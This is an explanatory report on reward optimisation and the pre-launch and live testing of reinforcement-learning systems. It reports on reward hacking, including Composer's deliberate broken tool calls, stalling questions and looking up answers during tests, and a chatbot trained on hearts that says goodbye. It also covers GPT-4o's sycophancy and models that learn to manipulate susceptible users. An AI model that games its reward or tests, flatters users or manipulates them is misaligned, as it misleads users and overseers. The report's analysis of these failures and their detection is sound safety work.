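| β | Share of answer C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 94% | 0.639 | 0.43 |

The reward rises throughout, but quality rises only at first, as A displaces B, and then falls as C displaces A. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the phase in which the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises. In experiments summarised in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that the gap between the two rewards grows along predictable curves as optimisation gets stronger. An engineer would like to stop training near β = 30, but finding that point takes a separate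 measure of quality because the reward doesn't show where it is.

A proxy reward can fail without making a model's answers worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the model came to write more like a lawyer but reasoned no better, and the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

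Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. How much harm this does depends partly on the proxy's rare errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme differences in quality, the highest scores mostly reflect errors. Further optimisation is then useless or harmful.

### When needs change and the policy does not

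A reward can also stop matching what people want when the policy is not being trained. Suppose a cooling plant's reward is minus the energy it uses. One policy uses 100 units a day, 40 of them in the afternoon. Another chills water overnight and uses 105 units, but only 20 in the afternoon. At a flat price of 1 per unit, the first policy costs less. If the building's owner then moves to a tariff that triples the afternoon price, the first policy costs 180 a day and the second 145, but the reward still ranks the first higher because it counts only energy use.

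The plant, the policy and its scores have not changed, so a change detector that monitors them will find nothing. If the reward had been minus the electricity bill, it would have reflected the new tariff automatically. Because it wasn't, someone has to notice that the owner's goal has changed and rewrite the reward to match.

Users' needs can change in the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of even a year earlier. Rewarding replies that users like may do little harm when they want a birthday poem, but it may favor the wrong reply when they are deciding whether to act on a grievance.

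### Training Composer on live use

The fullest public account of a reward going wrong in a deployed system comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its model Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code for a programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), explains how the company trains Composer on real use. Most of the model's training happens in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a computer well but simulate the user poorly. Training on real use removes the need to simulate the user.

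In each cycle, the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor's data systems turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a suite of tests, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if there is no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours.

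A short cycle keeps the data fresh and also means that the data come from the model being trained or a nearly identical one. Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older version's data would raise the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Live training can't build a model from nothing. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, points out that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. In simulation, a model can also attempt the same task 16 or 128 times so that the attempts can be compared, but with a live user it gets only one. Composer's users mostly respond within an hour of an edit, but an agent that works alone for half a day will get feedback far less often, so the training cycle will eventually have to lengthen.

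In live A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the method improved Composer 1.5 on three measures. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are modest, and the first two are hard to interpret because kept edits and unhappy messages are the kind of signal that live training uses as a reward. They confirm that training improved what it aimed at, but are weaker evidence that programmers ended up with better software. Cursor gives neither the baselines nor the full reward, and Cassano declined to describe the reward signal for Composer 2 when Sequoia's interviewer asked.

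### Broken tool calls and needless questions

The first exploit came from a rule for cleaning data. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and sometimes a call is invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward.

The model learned to make broken calls even though those examples never reached the training data. This likely happened because valid attempts at hard tasks mostly scored badly, so training made them less probable, while nothing made broken calls less probable. If a valid attempt succeeds one time in five, and success scores +1 and failure −1, its average score is −0.6. A broken call effectively scored 0, which is higher. Cursor's staff corrected this by keeping the broken calls in the training data and scoring them as failures.

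The second exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too many, and the share of replies containing edits began to fall steeply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

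Shrinking the final reward with every extra turn is a common remedy for endless questions, but it would probably have failed here. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses this remedy. With a discount factor of 0.9, a question is worth asking only if it raises the final reward by more than a ninth. This works because the paper's rewards are never negative. If a bad edit scores −1, asking one question first reduces the penalty to −0.9, so the discount makes stalling more attractive.

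### Is each exploit a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every stage from data collection to scoring can have a flaw, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

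This is right for exploits that annoy people, because a programmer who asks for a fix and gets a fourth question will complain or leave. Even so, Jackson and colleagues credit a graph of edit rates with exposing the questions, and they do not say how anyone found the broken calls. The argument also assumes that the reward measures what users want, which is in doubt. Jackson and colleagues themselves state that a rising reward guarantees a better model provided that this condition holds.

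Kept edits measure what programmers notice at the time, so some exploits would produce no immediate complaint. If Composer learned to hide errors by making a program ignore them, the code would run, the programmer would keep the edit and the reward would go up. The bug report might arrive months later, when the program lost somebody's data, and nobody would trace it to the five-hour training cycle that caused it.

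Cursor's later work also weakens the contrast with simulators. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model used a leftover cache file to work out what the deleted code had looked like. In another case, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct the programming interface of third-party software. No user was there to object, but staff found both tricks using AI monitoring agents that examine what a model did.

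Cursor used the same approach on SWE-bench Pro, a public test of software repair. An auditing agent found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the known fix instead of working it out in 63 per cent of its successes. After Cursor hid the code's history and restricted internet access, that model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. Inspecting the work can therefore catch cheating in a simulator, but a hack can survive in live use if users overlook it.

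The argument fails altogether when users like the exploit. Their reactions then count in its favour.

### Learning from hearts

Meta tested this kind of feedback on its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a reply would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. They chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts correlated more strongly with users returning. Users who gave hearts 10 percentage points more often on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week.

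The predictor worked well as a forecast. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version went live. The team then used it as a reward, alongside existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions in live use with at least a million prompts each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
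| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. So the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When training put the most weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye in every turn while the user was trying to continue the conversation. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. They also became more cheerful, which may explain most of the extra hearts.

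The percentages make the gain look bigger than it was. At baseline, one reply in a thousand received a heart, so a 28 per cent increase means 280 extra hearts per million replies, compared with about 20,000 extra goodbyes. The smaller gain is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of under 1 per cent to nearly 19 per cent.

Han and colleagues describe the method as raising hearts by up to 28 per cent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but by their own figures the version that achieved this lost 16 per cent of its helpfulness score. They preferred the middle version. They found the goodbyes by reading replies, which they admit doesn't scale. They suggest that future work reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would make helpfulness a constraint rather than something training can trade away.

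User feedback is also sparse and sometimes wrong. *WildReward* (2026) classified the messages people wrote after 10,000 chatbot replies. About 82 per cent expressed no opinion of the reply and 17 per cent were negative. Some of the negative messages objected to a correct refusal. Meta's predictor learned the same bias against refusals. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias.

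In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Averages can hide such behaviour, and a tester who sampled conversations at random would be unlikely to find it.

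Users' corrections may be a safer signal than their ratings. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent compared the code that a completion tool suggested with the code the programmer eventually left in that spot, then trained the tool to produce the final version. Programmers accepted 35.7 per cent of its suggestions afterwards, up from 25.7 per cent. A correction contains the better answer rather than just a sign, such as a heart, that a reply pleased someone, so there is less for a model to exploit. But if the programmer overlooks a flaw, the tool learns to reproduce it, and a higher acceptance rate would not reveal the problem.

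### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user asked as a joke whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

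On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

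Shapira and colleagues explain how a small bias in ratings becomes a large one in behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30 per cent of the time, and agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction. By the formula above, with β = 2, agreement rises to 54 per cent. If the model starts at 1 per cent because it is confident in the correct answer, agreement rises only to about 3 per cent. The team tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the average reward was higher for agreeing than for correcting. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

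They also suggest, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That person may share the mistake or enjoy the support. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to stop agreement from rising (0.5 in the example). This requires software that can recognise such agreement, and a model in training could learn to exploit that software's errors too.

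OpenAI's tests before the launch missed this. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users were also more likely to come back each day. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

Before each release, OpenAI has experienced staff talk to the new model in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone opened a discussion channel about its sycophancy. Managers gave more weight to the model's good metrics and released it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

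OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that behavioural problems, including sycophancy and unreliability, can block a release even when the A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an early trial for volunteers and reward long-term satisfaction more heavily.

The episode supports Cursor's argument less than it first seems to. Users complained and the update was gone within days, but the users in the A/B test had liked it. The complaints came from the most vocal users after the full release, when the flattery had become absurd enough to share as a joke. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that it was. OpenAI made this less sycophantic version the default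 again because it did not want to lose the version's gains in science and coding.

Sycophancy is a milder fault, but it can still affect how users behave. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict.

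The pressure on the company continued. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Daily use matters to OpenAI's business, but it is a poor guide to whether a lonely person benefits from talking to ChatGPT every day.

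### What automatic checks caught

Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward favoured metaphors with creatures in them. Replies with that personality made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per reply as the rest. Mentions also increased in replies without the Nerdy setting, partly because later models were trained on text that earlier ones had generated.

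No test flagged the model's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in its answers asked colleagues to count them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then did most of the tracing by comparing training answers with and without the creatures. One reward stood out because it scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Staff removed that reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and ended up with the same habit.

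| Fault | What first exposed it | What people had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Composer's needless questions | A monitored edit rate | When a question is better than an edit |
| Composer 2.5's recovered code | Monitoring agents | That recovering an answer doesn't count as solving the task |
| Meta AI's goodbyes | Researchers reading replies | How much helpfulness to give up for hearts |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Expert testers, then users | Whether testers' unease outweighs good figures |
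| Goblins | Users and staff | How much whimsy is too much |

Automatic checks worked best when a fault changed a number that people already monitored or broke a rule that someone could write down. Cursor's software recognised invalid tool calls, which are about the easiest fault for a computer to detect, but people made a mistake in deciding what to do with them. The word "bye" is just as easy to count, but a researcher first has to read enough replies to think of counting it.

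Flattery is harder to check for, because ratings, return visits and A/B tests all reflect the reactions of the people being flattered. A check needs a standard that does not depend on those reactions. OpenAI had such a standard in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and already discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI did not require the April update to pass a test for sycophancy.

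## Testing reliability before launch

Tests can measure the right thing, unlike GPT-4o's, and still leave it unclear whether a system is reliable. Suppose everyone accepts energy use as the measure for a cooling controller. Its engineers still need separate tests to find out whether retraining would produce an equally good controller, whether the controller performs steadily across situations, and whether its test results predict what it will do in a real building.

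### Repeating the training

A neural network starts training from random weights and the learner tries actions at random, so two runs with identical settings can produce different policies. Engineers repeat the training with different random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random-number generator) to see how much the resulting policy depends on chance.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained identical learners 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In one task, where a motor has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30 per cent of the runs with PPO, a standard algorithm, failed. Those runs scored below the range given by a common summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. In a simplified version, if 70 of 100 runs score 800 out of 1,000 and the other 30 score zero, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation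 is about 370, so the range runs from roughly 190 to 930 and excludes all the failed runs.

| Summary of the 100 runs | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 560 |
| Standard error of the mean | 37 |
| Mean plus or minus one standard deviation | About 190 to 930 |
| Interquartile mean | 720 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0 to 800 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 0 |

No run scored near the mean. The standard error measures uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of the runs. With 10,000 runs, the standard error would fall below 4, but three runs in ten would still fail.

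The interquartile mean, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) made popular, leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to nine seeds by dropping the two best and two worst runs and averaging the middle five. The measure is sensible for comparing algorithms, because one freak run cannot decide the result, but poor for judging risk, because the runs it drops include the failures. The reward-repair paper's main results originally came from three seeds. If three runs in ten fail, all three seeds will succeed 34 per cent of the time, and all nine will succeed 4 per cent of the time.

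Tanaka and Mahmood prefer the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, divided by the range of possible scores. In the example above it is 80 per cent. Across 21 tasks that four algorithms could all learn, this measure averaged 29 per cent for PPO, 20 for SAC, 18 for TD-MPC2 and 12 for TD-MPC. The largest value in their supervised-learning experiments was 5 per cent. These figures cover whole training runs, so they include differences in how fast each run learned, but the algorithms ranked in the same order over the last stretch of training.

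An operator who plans to freeze a policy can tolerate much of this variation by training ten policies and discarding the bad ones, provided that the tests can identify them. Scheduled retraining is riskier because every new version is another chance of failure. At the pendulum task's failure rate, a system retrained daily would have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one failed version in a week.

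Some design choices make training more dependable, such as the inventory formula in Alibaba's stock-replenishment system. Rawat reports that without the formula, PPO beat a rival training method only after 32 combinations of settings had been tried. With the formula, it took seven. Other remedies suit only some algorithms. Tanaka and Mahmood found that rescaling the signals inside the network narrowed the spread of results for PPO but mostly left SAC's unchanged or made it wider.

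### Steady performance across situations

An average over situations can hide failures, just as an average over runs can. Suppose one cooling policy uses 90 units of energy on nine days in ten and 190 on the tenth. It averages 100 units a day, which looks better than a policy that always uses 102. On the worst tenth of days, however, the first policy uses 190 units while the second still uses 102.

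*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) calls a method robust if it copes with the relevant uncertainty in the environment and in the information the system receives. In the best-known early test of this, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took four simulated tasks and added the difficulties of real equipment, such as delays, noise, faulty sensors and changing body parts. They ran two algorithms with five seeds for each setting. These are the average scores for one of the algorithms, D4PG, out of about 1,000.

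| Difficulties added | Pole on a cart | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| All, mild | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| All, medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| All, severe | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

In the mild setting, actions and sensor readings arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late. There was a little noise, each sensor had a 1 per cent chance of sticking or dropping out for a step, and the learner received ten meaningless extra readings. Each difficulty alone left the scores close to their best, but together they cut the two-legged walker's score almost in half. When the team added difficulties one at a time, late actions and late sensor readings did much more damage than late rewards or meaningless readings. Late rewards did little harm in most tasks until the delay reached about 100 steps, and meaningless readings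 mainly slowed the learning.

One difficulty can make another worse. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) tested a method designed to handle delays. Without noise, performance dropped at first but fell little further as the delay grew. With noise equal to 5 per cent of the range of each action, longer delays reduced performance noticeably more. The likely reason is that a learner can predict where a machine without noise will be when a delayed action takes effect, but noise makes that prediction less accurate with each step.

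The table is now mainly of historical interest. Both algorithms date from 2018, and neither had a special way to handle these conditions. They also trained under the added difficulties, so the scores show how well they learned in bad conditions, not how well a finished policy copes when conditions get worse. Later results on realistic tasks are more encouraging. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) found that standard algorithms were competitive with rule-based controllers.

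In October 2026, Chen, Hu and colleagues published *RobustRLlib*, a much larger test of finished policies. They trained each policy, froze it and then changed its conditions, using 273 kinds of disturbance in all. Methods designed for robustness beat standard ones by 10.3 points on a scale of roughly 100 under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the most severe. Methods did not reliably do best against the kind of disturbance they were designed to resist.

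Methods still handle combined disturbances poorly. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, the best method trained through live interaction and the best trained on recorded data both fell below half their normal scores. The most harmful single disturbance was a change in the dynamics, but the second most harmful depended on the task. Delay reduced a hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because the robot falls if it corrects its movement too late. A robot arm's score fell by a quarter when its target moved.

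The size of a disturbance was a poor predictor of its effect. Blurring a robot's camera images changed them by only 13 per cent but cut performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the images seven times as much but did almost no harm. A high score did not guarantee safety either. In a drawer-opening task, two methods both scored 99.6 per cent, but one stayed within the robot's joint limits in 84 per cent of attempts and the other never did.

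Nobody can test every combination of difficulties. Ten difficulties, each either absent or present at one of three levels, give over a million combinations. Testers have to pick the ones that matter for their machine, and for a cooling plant that probably means a hot day with a worn pump and a sensor that reads low.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses data recorded under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform, without the risk of using the new policy live. The basic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to records the new policy would have been likely to produce.

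Let μ(a | s) be the probability that the old policy chose action a in state s, and π(a | s) the same for the new policy. A record τ (tau) lists the states and actions of one run, and G(τ) is its total reward. Under the old policy, the probability of the record is

p_μ(τ) = P(s₁) × μ(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × μ(a₂ | s₂) × …

Replacing each μ with π gives its probability under the new policy, p_π(τ). The new policy's expected return is the sum of p_π(τ) × G(τ) over all possible records. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_μ(τ) leaves the sum unchanged:

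J(π) = Σ p_μ(τ) × [p_π(τ) / p_μ(τ)] × G(τ)

This is now an average over records made by the old policy, with each return multiplied by a weight, the ratio in square brackets. The dynamics P appear in both halves of the ratio and cancel, which leaves

w(τ) = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂)] × …

The estimate is therefore the average of w × G over the n records. Engineers don't need to know how the plant works to calculate it, but the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, and they must know those chances. Facebook's notification system stores the probability with each decision for this reason. The method also requires that nothing outside the records influenced both the choice and the result. Staff would violate this condition if they overrode the controller whenever they heard a pump rattle.

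The weights cause problems when runs are long. Suppose each recorded run has ten steps, with two possible actions at each step. The old policy chose each action with probability 0.5, while the new policy chooses one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Each step multiplies the run's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the recorded action is the one the new policy is more likely to choose, and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it is the other.

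| Steps that match | Records out of 1,024 | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 | 35% |
| 9 | 10 | 40 | 39% |
| 8 | 45 | 4.4 | 19% |
| 7 or fewer | 968 | Under 0.5 | 7% |

On average, only one record in 1,024 matches the new policy at all ten steps, but these records carry over a third of the total weight. A log of 1,000 records has a 38 per cent chance of containing none of them. The average squared weight is 1.64 per step, or about 141 over ten steps, so 1,000 old records provide about as much information as seven collected under the new policy. At the same rate per step, the average squared weight for one day at a cooling plant that makes 288 decisions a day would be a 62-digit number.

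Rawat calculated that the variance of the weights in a simulated family-support programme rises from 2.8 with four steps to 5.8 billion with 64. When Rawat instead estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated runs, the estimate for 64 steps was lower than the one for 32, though the true variance cannot fall as steps are added. The records that produce the huge variance are so rare that none appeared in the runs. A team with such a log could wrongly conclude that its estimate was precise.

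Other methods reduce the problem by adding assumptions. The direct method builds a model of rewards and transitions from the records and uses it to calculate the new policy's return. A doubly robust estimate starts from such a model and uses the weights to correct its errors. With 2,000 records of 16 steps, the typical errors in Rawat's test were 1.56 for plain importance sampling, 0.37 for the doubly robust method and 0.11 for the direct method. In a smaller test with a deliberately wrong model, the direct method had an average error, or bias, of 0.38, compared with 0.02 for the doubly robust method. The direct method still had the smaller typical error, 0.41 against 0.78, but more records would not remove its bias.

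Rawat also describes an analysis of a real trial, HeartSteps, in which a phone app sent suggestions to be active. Using records from 37 people, the analysts compared a rule of sending suggestions only when people were at home or work with never sending any. They estimated that the rule added about 55 steps (22 per cent) in the following half hour, but the confidence interval just included zero. The records were useful for deciding what to try next but could not establish that the rule worked.

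Unlimited records would solve the problem of rare matches, but they would not help if the plant had changed. The transition probabilities cancel out of the weight only if they are the same in the records as in future use. In the earlier cooling plant example, wear raised the cost of a high-load day at the usual set-point from 100 to 130. Suppose the alternative set-point costs 115 both before and after the wear. With more old records, the estimates converge on 100 and 115, so they rank the usual set-point first even though it now costs more. The correct weight would include the ratio of the new transition probabilities to the old ones, which nobody can calculate without data from the worn plant. A change in the mix of starting conditions has the same effect.

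### Simulators

A simulator can test actions that don't appear in the records. Meta uses one to train airflow controllers for its data centres, because learning on the live cooling system could overheat the servers. The simulator is a physical model of the building's shape and materials, the cooling equipment and its efficiency. It solves differential equations to predict temperatures, air pressure and energy use from the weather, the servers' load and the set-points.

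Training starts from real past conditions. For each one, the software samples possible airflow settings, and the simulator predicts the next state and the reward. The settings with the best rewards then become examples for updating the policy. Engineers can also simulate weather that a site has never had, or a newly opened data centre with no records.

In 2021 Meta let the learned policy set the airflow directly in one region. Over the next couple of years, the policy cut the supply fans' energy use by an average of 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent, and Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification. Meta then began extending the system to other existing data centres. The pilot is good evidence that the simulator was accurate enough for choosing one set-point within fixed temperature and humidity limits, but Meta does not report the simulator's error or describe a controlled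 comparison like BCOOLER's alternating-day tests.

Small errors in a simulator can grow because each prediction is the starting point for the next. Suppose a simulator adds a new error of 0.1 degrees at every five-minute step. After an hour, the total error is 0.7 degrees if the modelled building shrinks earlier errors by a tenth at each step, but 2.1 degrees and rising if it amplifies them by a tenth. A simulator that predicts the next five minutes well may still be useless for planning an afternoon.

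Choosing the best of several policies adds another error. If ten policies are equally good and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, the winner will look about 0.8 per cent better than it is. This may partly explain why simulated gains shrink in live use. Meta's advertising team picked a bidding policy that gained more than 0.5 per cent in a simulator. The policy gained 0.17 per cent in one live test and 0.16 per cent in a second, so the live result was repeatable and the simulator's estimate was too high. The saving from YouTube's video encoder also fell, from 6.3 per cent of bits on stored clips to 4 per cent on live traffic.

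### From shadow runs to full release

The next step is usually a shadow run, in which the new policy receives live data and computes its choices while the old policy stays in control. Engineers can check that the new policy responds in time, handles missing readings and stays within its action limits. They can also ask plant staff about choices that look odd. But the water temperature during the run results from the old policy's actions, so the run cannot show what the new policy's actions would have caused.

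Seeing the consequences of a new policy requires running it. A website can often show different versions to different users at the same time. This fails for ride-hailing, because two dispatch policies running in one city would compete for the same drivers. DiDi therefore ran a two-week switchback test in five cities, switching dispatch policies every three hours. Longer intervals between switches allow fewer comparisons, but with shorter intervals, each result depends more on where the previous policy left the drivers.

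The 1.3 per cent rise in driver income is an average weighted by each city's number of ride requests. Results in individual cities ranged from a 2.0 per cent rise to a 0.7 per cent fall, and the unweighted average of the five is 0.6 per cent. The two largest cities account for nearly all of the gain, so the weighted average is a better guide to the company's total than to what drivers in a small city would gain.

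Prices are also difficult to test, because it may be unlawful to charge customers different prices at the same time. Alibaba tested learned prices on its Tmall shopping site by comparing products that had them with similar products that staff priced by hand. It first compared two groups of products under the same pricing policy. The groups scored 1.00 and 0.99, so a large gap in the real test was unlikely to come only from how the products were matched.

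In a staged release, the new policy starts with a small share of the work and gets more if the results are good. Facebook screens its notification policies with six off-policy estimates and gives the best policies a fraction of live traffic. Early comparisons with the old system are neutral, but results improve as the policy retrains on data from its own decisions, so stopping at the first neutral result would mean rejecting a policy that was about to improve.

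Early stages can also overstate how well a system works. Alibaba first tried its replenishment policy on a hand-picked tenth of its international products, where it cut the time stock sat in warehouses by 9.5 days. After the full release, the reduction for international products was one day. The company measured the two results differently, but choosing favourable products for the pilot probably explains much of the gap. Some effects appear only at scale, as when Alibaba's bidding agents began to compete with one another.

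A fault that occurs once in 10,000 decisions on average has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 decisions. An app with a million users can reach that number in about an hour using a small share of its traffic. A single cooling plant that makes a decision every five minutes needs 104 days, which may cover only one season.

### A checklist for drones and other machines

A team can run all these tests and still overlook an important question. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist, SAFE-RL, to prevent this. Cyber-physical systems are machines under software control, such as drones. The checklist's three goals are readiness for real conditions, risk management, and human control, which it divides into ten subgoals and 17 questions. The questions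 cover topics such as the variety of training scenarios, automatic overrides, and whether the records would allow an investigation after a failure. Developers have to support each answer with evidence.

Three experts applied it to their own projects: keeping drones apart, planning drone routes to save battery power, and controlling small ground vehicles. One question was whether the system could detect situations outside its training. The expert on drone separation described an alarm based on how far new readings lie from the training data, relative to that data's usual spread. The route-planning expert had no complete answer and assumed that the drone would already have some fault detection on board. Another question was whether a human overseer could see the factors that most affect safety. Both drone experts described displays that would show these factors. The ground-vehicle expert said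 the question did not apply because only the people who trained the vehicles oversaw them in use.

The checklist therefore exposed an unfinished safeguard and a system with no separate overseer. The trial was useful but small. Two of the three experts were co-authors, all three assessed their own work, and some answers describe plans. Dearstyne and colleagues do not report that anyone changed a design or held back a launch as a result.

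A "yes" also doesn't show how well a safeguard works. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an alarm based only on how much the images had changed would have reacted more strongly to a harmless change in brightness than to blur that ruined performance. To find out whether such an alarm works, someone would have to test it against faults that harm performance.

### Launch decisions that need judgement

A team can use statistics to measure its confidence in a result, but it has to decide how much confidence to require, however much data it has. Rawat gives a formula for a lower bound on a new policy's return, and a cautious team could require that bound to exceed the old policy's return. In the ten-step example, with returns between 0 and 1, bringing the bound within 0.1 of the estimate takes up to about 160,000 records at 95 per cent confidence and about 330,000 at 99.9 per cent. A one-in-twenty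 chance of being wrong may be acceptable for notifications, but it probably isn't for the temperature of a clinic.

Teams also have to decide how to weigh different kinds of harm, because a test can only measure them. Alibaba's replenishment policy balances empty shelves against idle stock, and the company decided that reducing the share of days out of stock by one percentage point was worth as much as holding about two days' less stock. Somebody at DiDi had to decide whether a gain in the large cities justified a possible loss in a small one.

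How much testing a system needs before launch depends a lot on how easily people can undo the launch. DiDi could return a city to the old dispatcher at the next three-hour switch, so it could risk live mistakes and learn from them. Google has used a learned policy called AlphaChip to lay out parts of its computer chips. Nobody can change the layout once a factory has made the chips, so nearly all the checking has to happen before then. A cooling plant falls between these two cases because staff can restore the old controller in seconds, but a hot building cools slowly.

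## Monitoring, fallback and redesign of a running system

Before staff can restore a cooling plant's old controller, they have to notice a problem and work out whether the new controller caused it. The teams running two health app trials published unusually full records of this kind of work, including faults as small as a single failed request for data. In both trials, a policy that kept learning decided when to send people supportive messages. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe how they monitored both in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*.

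### What the two apps decided

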